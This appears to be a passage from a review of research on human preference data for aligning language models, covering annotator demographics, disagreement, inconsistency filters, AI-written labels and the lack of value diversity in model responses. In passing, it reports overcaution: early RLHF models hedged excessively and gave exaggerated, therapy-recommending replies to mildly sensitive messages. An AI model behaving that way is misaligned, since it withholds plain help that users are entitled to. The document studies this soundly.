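Ratings of one uncensored model's answers about gender may not carry over to ordinary use. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected much broader data in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people held with 21 language models in late 2023. They recruited English speakers through Prolific. The samples for the United Kingdom and the United States each had at least 300 people and roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere, with quotas to give each world region a similar number of people. The participants were born in 75 countries but were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

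Each PRISM participant gave their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, level of English, and countries of birth and residence. They also described their values in their own words. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to their values, and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". Every rating is linked to the participant's profile, so researchers have since used PRISM to audit reward models.

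Participants from different groups raised somewhat different topics. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. A model could therefore do badly with a group just because it handles that group's favourite topics badly. To limit this, Kirk and colleagues compared models using only participants who had held equal numbers of each type of conversation. The rankings still varied by region. Compared with the overall order, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B seven higher in Africa. But these are the largest differences among 21 models, and the order near the top changed considerably even between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences are surely noise.

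Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting one group choose a model for everybody. They drew 100 people at random from a group, selected the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how the rest of the sample had rated it. In the American data, panels of men tended to choose models that served the population worse than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of White participants appeared to do better than representative panels by the whole population's average rating, so a developer who looked only at that average would have picked the all-White panel, even though its choices left non-White participants worse off. Even the most popular model came first only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it beside three others.

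*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a more recent and much larger study by Prolific employees, collected pairwise comparisons of 28 newer models from 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants chose their own topics, and both models in a pair received the same messages. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over, and in Britain it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Ranks exaggerate some of these differences because many of the lower-placed models had nearly equal scores, so a slight change in opinion could move a model several places.

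### Safety ratings and intersecting identities

In the PRISM study, participants mostly judged answers to their own questions. An earlier dataset from Google allows a stricter comparison because every rater judged every conversation. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers then removed careless raters, leaving 104.

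*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. About 70 percent of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36 percent of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Raters also disagreed within each group, so a developer who picked one of these Black raters at random to represent the group would have had about a 30 percent chance of missing its majority view.

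This was one conversation, chosen as an illustration. Homan and colleagues analysed it with other DICES data, for a total of 1,340 conversations and 252 raters from the United States and India. When they held other characteristics constant, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to report a safety problem, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were roughly half those of White men. A dataset that recorded only "Asian" or only "woman" would combine these opposite tendencies.

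Intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, refers to experiences that come from holding several identities at once. It is hard to study because each added characteristic makes the groups of raters smaller. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for 120 raters across three age groups and four ethnic groups, or ten people per combination before any division by gender. The data that Homan and colleagues analysed included only ten Indigenous raters. Estimates for groups this small depend heavily on which people signed up.

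Judgments also differed by professional role. Aroyo and colleagues compared the majority verdict of the DICES raters with that of an in-house safety expert, and the two differed on 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the expert judged the conversation unsafe while most of the raters judged it safe.

### How much of the disagreement demographics explain

Statisticians split the variation in ratings into a part between groups and a part within them. Suppose a group makes up a share $p$ of the raters, and its average differs from everyone else's by $d$ standard deviations, where the standard deviation measures the spread within each group. The share of all variation that lies between the groups is

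$$\frac{p(1-p)d^2}{p(1-p)d^2 + 1}$$

If the average ratings of two equally sized groups differ by half a standard deviation, group membership accounts for 6 percent of the variation in ratings. Researchers would easily detect this gap in a large sample, but the other 94 percent of the variation is disagreement among members of the same group. With bell-shaped ratings, a random member of the more generous group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group only 64 percent of the time. If one group makes up just 10 percent of the raters, the same gap accounts for only 2 percent of the variation, even though it can matter a great deal to that group.

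In most measurements, raters' characteristics explain a small share of the variation in their ratings. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) examined ten sets of ratings of texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' characteristics explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variation, and the highest figure came from a dataset that also recorded attitudes and habits. Differences between the texts usually explained far more. Between about a quarter and 70 percent of the variation remained unexplained, which could reflect personal conviction, life experience or inconsistency. By contrast, similar characteristics explained 72 percent of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

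*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports similar results for social media posts about American elections. The strongest link was between raters' political ideology and whether they labelled a post as speculation, but ideology accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in that label.

In the analysis of the DICES data by Homan and colleagues, demographics and the phase of data collection together explained 28 percent of the variation in safety ratings. Demographics alone must explain less, because the phases included different conversations and raters, and phase was linked to the largest differences in the ratings. Letting ethnicity interact with the other characteristics raised the total only from 28.1 to 29.7 percent. A combination of characteristics can matter greatly for a particular group, such as South Asian women, while adding little to the overall figure.

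Another way to measure how much group membership matters is to test whether demographics help a model predict a new person's answers. In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), researchers trained a language model with and without information about the annotators. For annotators who hadn't appeared in training, this information barely improved on predictions from the text alone. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025) found that demographics helped substantially only with opinion surveys, where party affiliation is a strong clue. It also tested PRISM, but with too few ratings for a firm result.

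Sorensen and colleagues also had a language model read some of each person's earlier ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. They then sorted people into clusters by these descriptions. In the DICES data, just two clusters preserved 60 percent of the useful information in people's earlier ratings, and clusters predicted new ratings better than the best demographic grouping of similar size. Many raters apparently fell into distinct clusters, but these cut across age, gender and ethnicity.

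These small percentages are compatible with the changes in rank that Kirk et al. and Petrova et al. found. If 52 percent of one group and 48 percent of another prefer response A, the two majorities prefer different responses, although group membership explains less than 0.2 percent of the variation in individual choices. Averaging over thousands of people can reveal a difference that is too small to help predict any one person's choice. Recruiting a few people from each group is therefore a weak safeguard for a developer, because their labels will mostly reflect their own views, and it takes many members of a group to estimate its average.

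## Telling real disagreement from noise, and deciding whose judgement counts

A dissenting label does not always reflect a dissenting view, because people also answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that preference datasets contain many labels of this kind. If they are right, a developer who preserved every disagreement would also preserve a good deal of noise, including some apparent minority views that nobody holds.

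One approach is to sort labels into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it. An annotator forms a constructed preference on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a misread response or a confusing task. The remaining labels reflect genuine preferences. Constructed preferences still carry some information, since a person who would choose A in 75 percent of settings weakly prefers A.

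### Measuring inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for inconsistency in the PRISM ratings of chatbot answers. They found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical items, and in 136 of them (20 percent) the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. But in 70 of those 136, the prompt was the same and the responses differed, so a person with stable tastes could have scored them differently.

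The clearest evidence is a set of 44 cases in which someone gave conflicting scores to the same response from the same model. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They relied heavily on the content, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. But PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, so a score may also have depended on the other answers. And because the researchers selected only conflicting scores, the 44 cases can't show how common such conflicts are.

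In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared people's ratings of three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version. The rate ranged from 5 percent for one pair to 24 percent for the reactor pair, so an average over three pairs is a rough estimate at best.

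### What happens when a developer filters annotators

A developer could respond by removing inconsistent annotators. To see what that would change, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}^{\mathrm{rand}}_{a}(t)\big]}$$

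The ratio divides the variance of an annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random. A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. The researchers then simulated five-person panels that labelled a prompt harmful if most members rated it above 50. Drawing panels from only the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering flipped the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts overall.

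Some of those flips would probably have happened if a random half of the annotators had been removed, because a panel of five can easily change its verdict on a prompt that divides people evenly. None of the simulated pools tested this. The ratio also compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one. An annotator who gives every prompt about drugs a 90 therefore gets a low ratio, while one who gives 10 to a question about side effects and 95 to a request for a recipe gets a high ratio, even though the second may have read more carefully. The filter could therefore favour people who apply blanket rules. The 18.6 percent figure shows that majority labels depend on who stays in the pool, but the researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering produces a better reward model.

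### Which annotators a filter removes

Filtering could make a reward less fair if it removed more people from some groups than from others. Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether demographics, politics or personality predicted the inconsistency ratio among 97 PluriHarms annotators, and found almost no relationship. But with so few annotators, they could have missed a substantial group difference. The estimated difference for Black annotators was 0.03, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.05 to 0.11, while annotators typically differed from one another by about 0.09. The researchers also didn't count how many members of each group their filter removed.

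Many other filters compare annotators with one another, which poses a more obvious risk to minorities. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on data in which other researchers had already identified the careless annotators, or spammers: 19 in the DICES safety data and 40 of the 207 workers in a survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The filters often removed people who merely disagreed. Most spammers looked just like everyone else, and the recognizable ones kept giving the same answer. Designers of such filters tend to assume that spammers click at random, but someone who always clicks "No" will agree well with a majority that usually says "No".

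Filtering worked best when it removed fewer than 5 percent of annotators. When it removed more, the average label moved away from the average among genuine annotators. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than keeping everyone. Fleisig and colleagues measured how much variety the labels lost, but not which groups lost members. Researchers could check this directly with the DICES data, which include raters' ethnicity, gender and age.

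A simulation shows how a filter for careless workers could wrongly flag a minority group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, 80 percent in one group and 20 percent in another, and varied how often the groups disagreed. Standard methods for inferring the correct label recovered the majority's answers but lost more of the minority's as disagreement increased. MACE, a widely used method, produced estimates of each annotator's reliability that correlated at 0.58 with the true values, compared with 0.81 for a method that was given each annotator's group. But the simulation gave each group a single true opinion on every item, whereas members of real groups disagree a great deal with one another.

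One alternative is to check whether each annotator answers consistently. *ARTICLE* (2024) recommends this because it keeps unusual views that are consistently held. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with other work in between, and estimate that this would add 5 to 10 percent to the cost. Developers can also use attention tests, which don't depend on anyone's opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed quality checks.

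These checks may still affect groups unequally. For example, people working in a second language might misread more of the test questions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful annotation work could push many people's choices in the same direction, which averaging would not remove, but they have not yet measured this. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) includes a dataset curator's account of text-quality filters removing African-American and Hispanic-American vernacular. A developer who judged annotators by their written explanations could make the same mistake.

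### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for reasons behind the disagreements in two general-purpose preference datasets. Four people judged each pair of responses in MultiPref, and three to five did in HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. HelpSteer2's creators left pairs with high disagreement out of the version they first released, so other developers training on it would have seen more agreement than there was among the annotators.

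The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and identified ten causes, several of which could apply to one pair. These were the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
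| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. But their scheme had no category for careless annotators, because "errors" refers to faults in the responses. A reader can nearly always find a plausible reason to prefer a shorter answer, and only a repeat judgement would show whether the annotator had that reason. The causes of disagreement they list also suggest that many disputes in ordinary preference data have little to do with religion or ethnicity. Such disputes would matter for fairness if, say, people with less schooling consistently preferred simpler explanations, which the researchers did not test.

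Reward models largely failed to reflect this disagreement, whatever its cause. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The gap between the model's scores for two responses averaged 1.57 when annotators agreed on the better one, and nearly as much, 1.34, when some strongly preferred one response and some the other. When most annotators called the pair a tie, the gap averaged 0.86.

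Bradley–Terry models were no better at detecting disagreement. A model that had learned where people disagree would usually give the two responses in a disputed pair closer scores than those in an undisputed pair. These models did so only 44 to 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than chance, even when the researchers trained them on every annotator's label. They had at most five labels per training pair, and had to predict disagreement on new pairs from the text alone. Training a language model on such scores rewards it for favouring one side of a dispute almost as strongly as for favouring an answer everyone likes.

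### When more than one answer is acceptable

Annotators can also choose different responses without objecting to each other's choice. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Someone from Sabah may well think of the later date. If annotators must pick one, the reward will favour whichever date more of them choose, even if most would accept both.

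The researchers therefore let people accept as many responses as they liked. Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, with three people judging the same three responses to each prompt. For 79 percent of prompts, at least two responses each got approval from two or more people. A method that kept only the most popular response would discard the others.

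Participants accepted 65 percent of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority approval. The 79 percent therefore shows that people accepted most answers, not that each answer reflected a distinct cultural outlook. The written explanations are better evidence. For a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three judges accepted a practical answer, and two also accepted one that discussed national identity, because it explained the tension between that identity and business habits. Chua and colleagues had 20 participants and don't claim to describe Malaysian opinion. But their method shows whether people on the losing side consider the winning answer unacceptable or merely second best, which a forced choice hides.

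### Three roles for an annotator

Better measurement can show that a disagreement is real, but whose view a developer should follow depends on why they consulted annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators.

In the first role, annotators extend the developer's own judgement to cases that its staff have no time to consider. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT this way, writing that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They marked down applicants who agreed with their labels less than 75 percent of the time. In the second role, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, they have the authority to settle a question as a representative sample of the public, and the developer has reason to follow their decision even if it disagrees.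 Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has such authority, which would require random or representative selection and probably also the developer's consent.

Two prompts show how much depends on the role. One asks for a painkiller's maximum daily dose, and the other asks when Malaysia became independent.

| Annotator's role | Who should label the dose? | Who should label the date? | What if a group is missing? |
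|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgement | People who apply the company's medical policy | People who apply its policy on contested history | No fault, if the labels match the developer's views |
| Evidence about facts | Doctors and pharmacists | Historians | The answer may be wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A sample of patients, on what they need explained | A representative sample of Malaysians | The estimate of those views may be wrong |
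| Authority | A sample of the public, on acceptable risk | A representative sample of Malaysians | The decision is unfair, even if the result is the same |

For the dose itself, Coyne recommends treating annotators as sources of factual evidence. Pharmacists' judgements then count for more than ordinary users', because a dose's safety doesn't depend on how many people approve it. Underrepresentation matters here mainly because it can make the judgements less accurate. If none of the experts treats people with liver disease, they may all approve a dose that would harm such patients. The annotators need varied knowledge, but they don't have to match the population. Coyne adds that excluding a group from judgements of fact can also wrong its members by treating their knowledge as if it doesn't count.

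The same prompt also raises the question of whether a chatbot should give the figure to anyone who asks or send them to a pharmacist first. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers faced a similar choice. Experts can estimate how many people each policy would harm or help, but medical training doesn't settle how much risk is worth accepting for easier access to information. Coyne recommends separating such questions and collecting labels for each from suitable people. A representative panel would have a stronger claim to decide the chatbot's policy than to decide the correct dose.

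With the Malaysian prompt, historians can confirm what happened in 1957 and 1963, but they have no special standing to say which event people mean by "independence". A developer would need a representative sample of Malaysians to find that out, and leaving out people from Sabah and Sarawak would distort the estimate. Selecting people by region might not be enough. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

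If Malaysians instead have authority over how a chatbot describes their country, excluding people from Sabah and Sarawak is wrong even if a panel that included them would have chosen the same answer. Whether the developer then combines the votes fairly is a separate question.

Developers often leave the annotator's role unstated. OpenAI told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that they could not tell whose standard to apply. One person might try to guess company policy while another gives a personal opinion. Coyne suspects this confusion explains some of the low agreement in preference data. Asking the same people again would not reveal the confusion, because each might repeat their earlier answers.

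The annotators' role also determines which of them a developer can justifiably remove. If they extend the developer's judgement, the developer can reasonably drop those who disagree with it. If they provide evidence about facts, the developer can test them on questions with known answers. If they provide evidence about public opinion, removing dissenters would bias the sample. And if they have authority, even a test of consistency is hard to defend, since citizens don't lose their vote for changing their minds. A developer could still exclude someone who clicked through without reading, because that person hasn't made a judgement. Coyne warns that a company might claim to follow its annotators while filtering out those who disagree with it. It would then appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping most of the control.

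## Who and what is missing from preference datasets

A reward model can learn only from the judgements in its dataset. Some people never become annotators, for instance because they don't speak the language of the work. Those who do follow instructions about what to value, read prompts that other people often chose, and pick from a few responses that a language model usually wrote. Any of these steps can leave out a group's preferences.

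### Who the annotators were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as annotators for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic had American crowdworkers choose the more helpful or the more harmful of two responses for the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' disclosures, summarizes those crowdworkers' backgrounds.

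Companies often keep preference data private, so Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) released a volunteer-built dataset with their paper *OpenAssistant Conversations*. In 2025, researchers at Meta collected Community Alignment, the newest of the four datasets below, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

| | InstructGPT | HH-RLHF | OpenAssistant | Community Alignment |
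|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | About 40 contractors | 115 crowdworkers | Over 13,500 volunteers | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
| Known background | 19 answered a survey: 50% male, 74% under 35, 89% with a degree | All in the US, 68% White, about 80% aged 45 or under | 270 answered a survey: 89% male, median age 26 | 59% male, 56% under 35, 8% aged 55 or over |
| Language | Over 96% English | English | 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish | 66% of comparisons not in English |
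| Agreement | 73% between annotators, 77% in a separate group | 63% between annotators and Anthropic's researchers | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text |
| Undisclosed | Background of the other half | Who made each choice | Background of 98% of volunteers | Annotators' religion |

OpenAI measured how often its annotators agreed with one another, while Anthropic measured how often its annotators agreed with its own staff, so Anthropic's 63 percent doesn't show that its annotators were less consistent. When hiring, OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers, and Anthropic favoured people who wrote well. A separate group of OpenAI annotators who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened annotators did.

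The missing groups vary by dataset. HH-RLHF's pool was mostly White and American, as is commonly assumed of preference datasets, but only 17 percent of the 19 InstructGPT survey respondents were American, and 53 percent described themselves as Southeast Asian. The 53 percent figure is unreliable because about four respondents were Filipino and another four Bangladeshi, and the published categories include no South Asian option, so some Bangladeshis probably chose the nearest label. None of the 19 was over 64 or Middle Eastern, but so few replies are weak evidence about the whole team.

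A headcount also doesn't show how much each person contributed. Anthropic's researchers found that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 percent of their data. If that share held for all 169,352 comparisons in the released dataset, those 20 made nearly 6,800 each on average. Kilcher and colleagues warn that a small number of enthusiasts contributed much of OpenAssistant, which probably gives their values and interests extra weight.

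A narrow pool of annotators does little harm if people outside it want the same things. OpenAI's researchers tested this by dividing their annotators into five groups, training reward models on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the held-out group, compared with 72.4 percent for annotators whose labels were used in training. That small drop suggests the reward didn't reflect only a few contractors' quirks. But all five groups came through the same two companies and the same screening, so the test doesn't measure how well the reward would suit people those companies wouldn't have hired.

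Other developers acknowledged similar limits. OpenAI wrote in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that members of groups affected by a model should help label its training data, though its own labellers were disproportionately White and American. Google's researchers acknowledged in *LaMDA* (2022) that their raters might not reflect the chatbot's users, since people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented. DeepMind reported in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) that all the annotators for its chatbot Sparrow lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as a first language, and that 81 percent were White.

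### Languages, instructions and prompts

Few annotators could have expressed a preference about a response in Swahili, for example. OpenAI's researchers found prompts in more than 20 languages besides English in the InstructGPT data, but these made up at most 4 percent of it and perhaps less than 1 percent. Annotators sometimes used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. A translation can show whether an answer is correct, but it is a poor guide to whether the original sounds natural or polite. InstructGPT still learned to follow instructions in French and other languages, although it often replied in English. So a capability can carry over from English data even when nobody has recorded what speakers of the other language prefer.

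Volunteer projects also have language gaps. OpenAssistant has so much Spanish because prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicized it. A language whose speakers had never heard of the project would be nearly absent, no matter how many people speak it.

The meaning of a preference label depends on the instructions annotators receive. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers also asked annotators to favor epistemic humility, and suspect that this is why the model hedged too much, even when asked what would happen to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball.

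Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful. For the harmlessness data, however, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and were instructed to choose the *more* harmful response, which then became part of the conversation. As a result, the dataset showed what to avoid, but after the opening exchange it contained few examples of handling a dangerous request thoughtfully. Early models trained on it often gave the same exaggerated reply to sensitive messages, and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Anthropic's researchers attribute this to the way they collected the data. A more diverse group of crowdworkers following the same instruction would probably have left the same gap in the data.

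The InstructGPT prompts came mainly from customers who had tried OpenAI's models through a web page called the Playground. For most of the project, customers joined from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, and the researchers acknowledge that this skewed the group towards OpenAI's own networks. Annotators couldn't see where a response would appear or who would read it, so they had to guess what the customers wanted. In PRISM, by contrast, people judged responses to their own messages.

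### What developers disclose now, and labels written by AI

More recent disclosures describe the workers' tasks but give no details about who the workers were. For Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic said it used several "data work platforms", whose workers chose preferred outputs, rated responses against various criteria and tried to provoke unsafe behaviour. *Decoding Alignment* quotes this passage and reports a similar one for Claude 4 in 2025. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or languages, or how many were subject experts, so outsiders can't tell from it which groups are underrepresented.

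Users may also be annotators. ChatGPT sometimes has users choose the better of two responses, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI trains reward models on these choices. If so, the prompts match real use much better than prompts written by contractors would. But frequent users would have more influence than occasional ones, and people who avoid ChatGPT because it serves them badly would have none.

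AI-written labels could fill some gaps, since a language model can judge responses in dozens of languages without fatigue or dropout. So far, the claim that these labels also inherit the skew of human data rests mostly on argument. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that AI judges and synthetic data shift important decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and whoever writes its instructions. That model has usually learned from earlier human preferences, so it could well pass on their gaps. A direct test would have an AI judge and members of several groups choose between the same pairs of responses, then compare how often the judge agreed with each group.

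An AI judge can also remove a minority's preferences from a dataset without being biased against its views. Suppose 80 of 100 people prefer response A to response B, and a judge has learned to predict the majority's choice. If it labels many pairs like this one, it always picks A. A Bradley–Terry model fit to the human labels would score A 1.39 higher than B. With the AI labels, a wider gap always fits better, and the data contain no sign that one person in five disagreed.

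### Responses that nobody was offered

The language model responses that annotators compare can be very similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* examines how much this matters by comparing what 15,000 people prefer with what 21 models write. The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country on age, gender, education and region.

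The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for a wedding toast or help talking to one's mother. Each participant saw 20 of them and chose among four responses to each. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers picked the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which favour individual autonomy and tolerance. A choice scored 0 for a traditional or survival response, 0.5 for a balanced one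 and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression one, and each person's score was the average of their choices.

People's scores varied widely within every country and centred on "balanced". Average scores differed little between countries, perhaps because the prompts were so ordinary. When the 21 models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

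The models' scores matched only 41 percent of the human preference scores. This figure is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, not the share of responses that people liked. Everyone else leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any model did.

The 41 percent figure probably understates how often a standard answer suits people, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53 percent, the French 51 percent, Brazilians 45 percent and Indians 35 percent. When the researchers included those choices, people's scores moved towards self-expression, though many in every country still leaned towards survival values.

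Dropping those choices also left little data per person. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, and an American typically had only five or six choices left, about three per dimension. Over three choices, someone who picked at random among the handpicked responses would have a 37 percent chance of averaging one third or less, which would make them appear to hold traditional or survival values. Some of the variation among people is therefore due to chance. The models' scores averaged over many more prompts, so chance can't explain why nearly all of them leaned the same way.

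The more important result for preference data concerns sets of four responses, the most that annotators normally see. The researchers sampled each set from one model, with the usual randomness in word choice. They report that 60 to 80 percent of sets contained no traditional response or no survival-oriented one, though their averages across models imply 85 percent for traditional responses and 70 percent for survival-oriented ones. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because a model can word its responses differently while still expressing the same values.

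### Why more annotators can't fill this gap

The researchers give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would want a reply that speaks of the support of their faith, and others a secular one about healing taking time. Suppose a model writes a spiritual reply with probability $p$. The chance that a set of four independent samples contains at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

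If $p$ is 4 percent, the chance is 15 percent, the same as the average for traditional responses in the study. In the other 85 percent of sets, a devout annotator must pick one secular reply over another, perhaps for its warmth or brevity. The dataset records that preference, but not that the annotator wanted something else.

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators wouldn't help when the spiritual reply is missing from the comparison, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of the two responses compared. If both are secular, a reward model that gives the spiritual reply a score of 3 fits the label exactly as well as one that gives it −3. More annotators, even devout ones, would only make the estimated difference between the two secular replies more precise. In practice, a neural network would still score the spiritual reply based on what it had learned from other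 prompts, but these labels couldn't correct that score if it were wrong.

OpenAssistant avoided part of this problem because people wrote most of its responses, but its mostly young, male volunteers have their own habits of expression. Kilcher and colleagues also suspect that their reward models improved their chatbots less than OpenAI's did partly because the reward models were trained on rankings of human-written text but had to score text from a language model during chatbot training.

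### Asking a model for responses that differ

The Meta researchers propose negatively correlated sampling, in which a set that already contains one kind of response becomes less likely to get another of the same kind. They told a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with a survival response rose from 30 to 53 percent. The share with a traditional response rose from 15 to 60 percent, which still left 40 percent without one. Models can evidently write such responses but seldom do so by default.

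The researchers then tested whether a model could learn each value through training. They built three versions of the dataset from the opening prompts of the PRISM conversations, using different responses in each: responses from a single Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from Llama. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always preferred, for example, the more traditional response. After training, GPT-4o also judged whether the new model's answers expressed that value more than the original model's did. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO after fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A win rate of 50 percent means no change.

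| Preferred value | One model | 21 models | Deliberately varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Adding 20 more models helped far less than asking one model for varied responses. The varied data even improved learning of self-expression and secular-rational values, which the models already favoured, because comparing responses that express the same values provides little information.

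With varied data, fine-tuned models' win rates ranged from 55 to 96 percent, a wider spread than the researchers' summary of a rise from near chance to around 70 to 90 percent. Ordinary data also helped somewhat, reaching 62 percent for survival values. When the researchers gave the smaller model ten example responses instead of retraining it, varied data did worse on survival values than the original PRISM responses, at 43 percent against 49.

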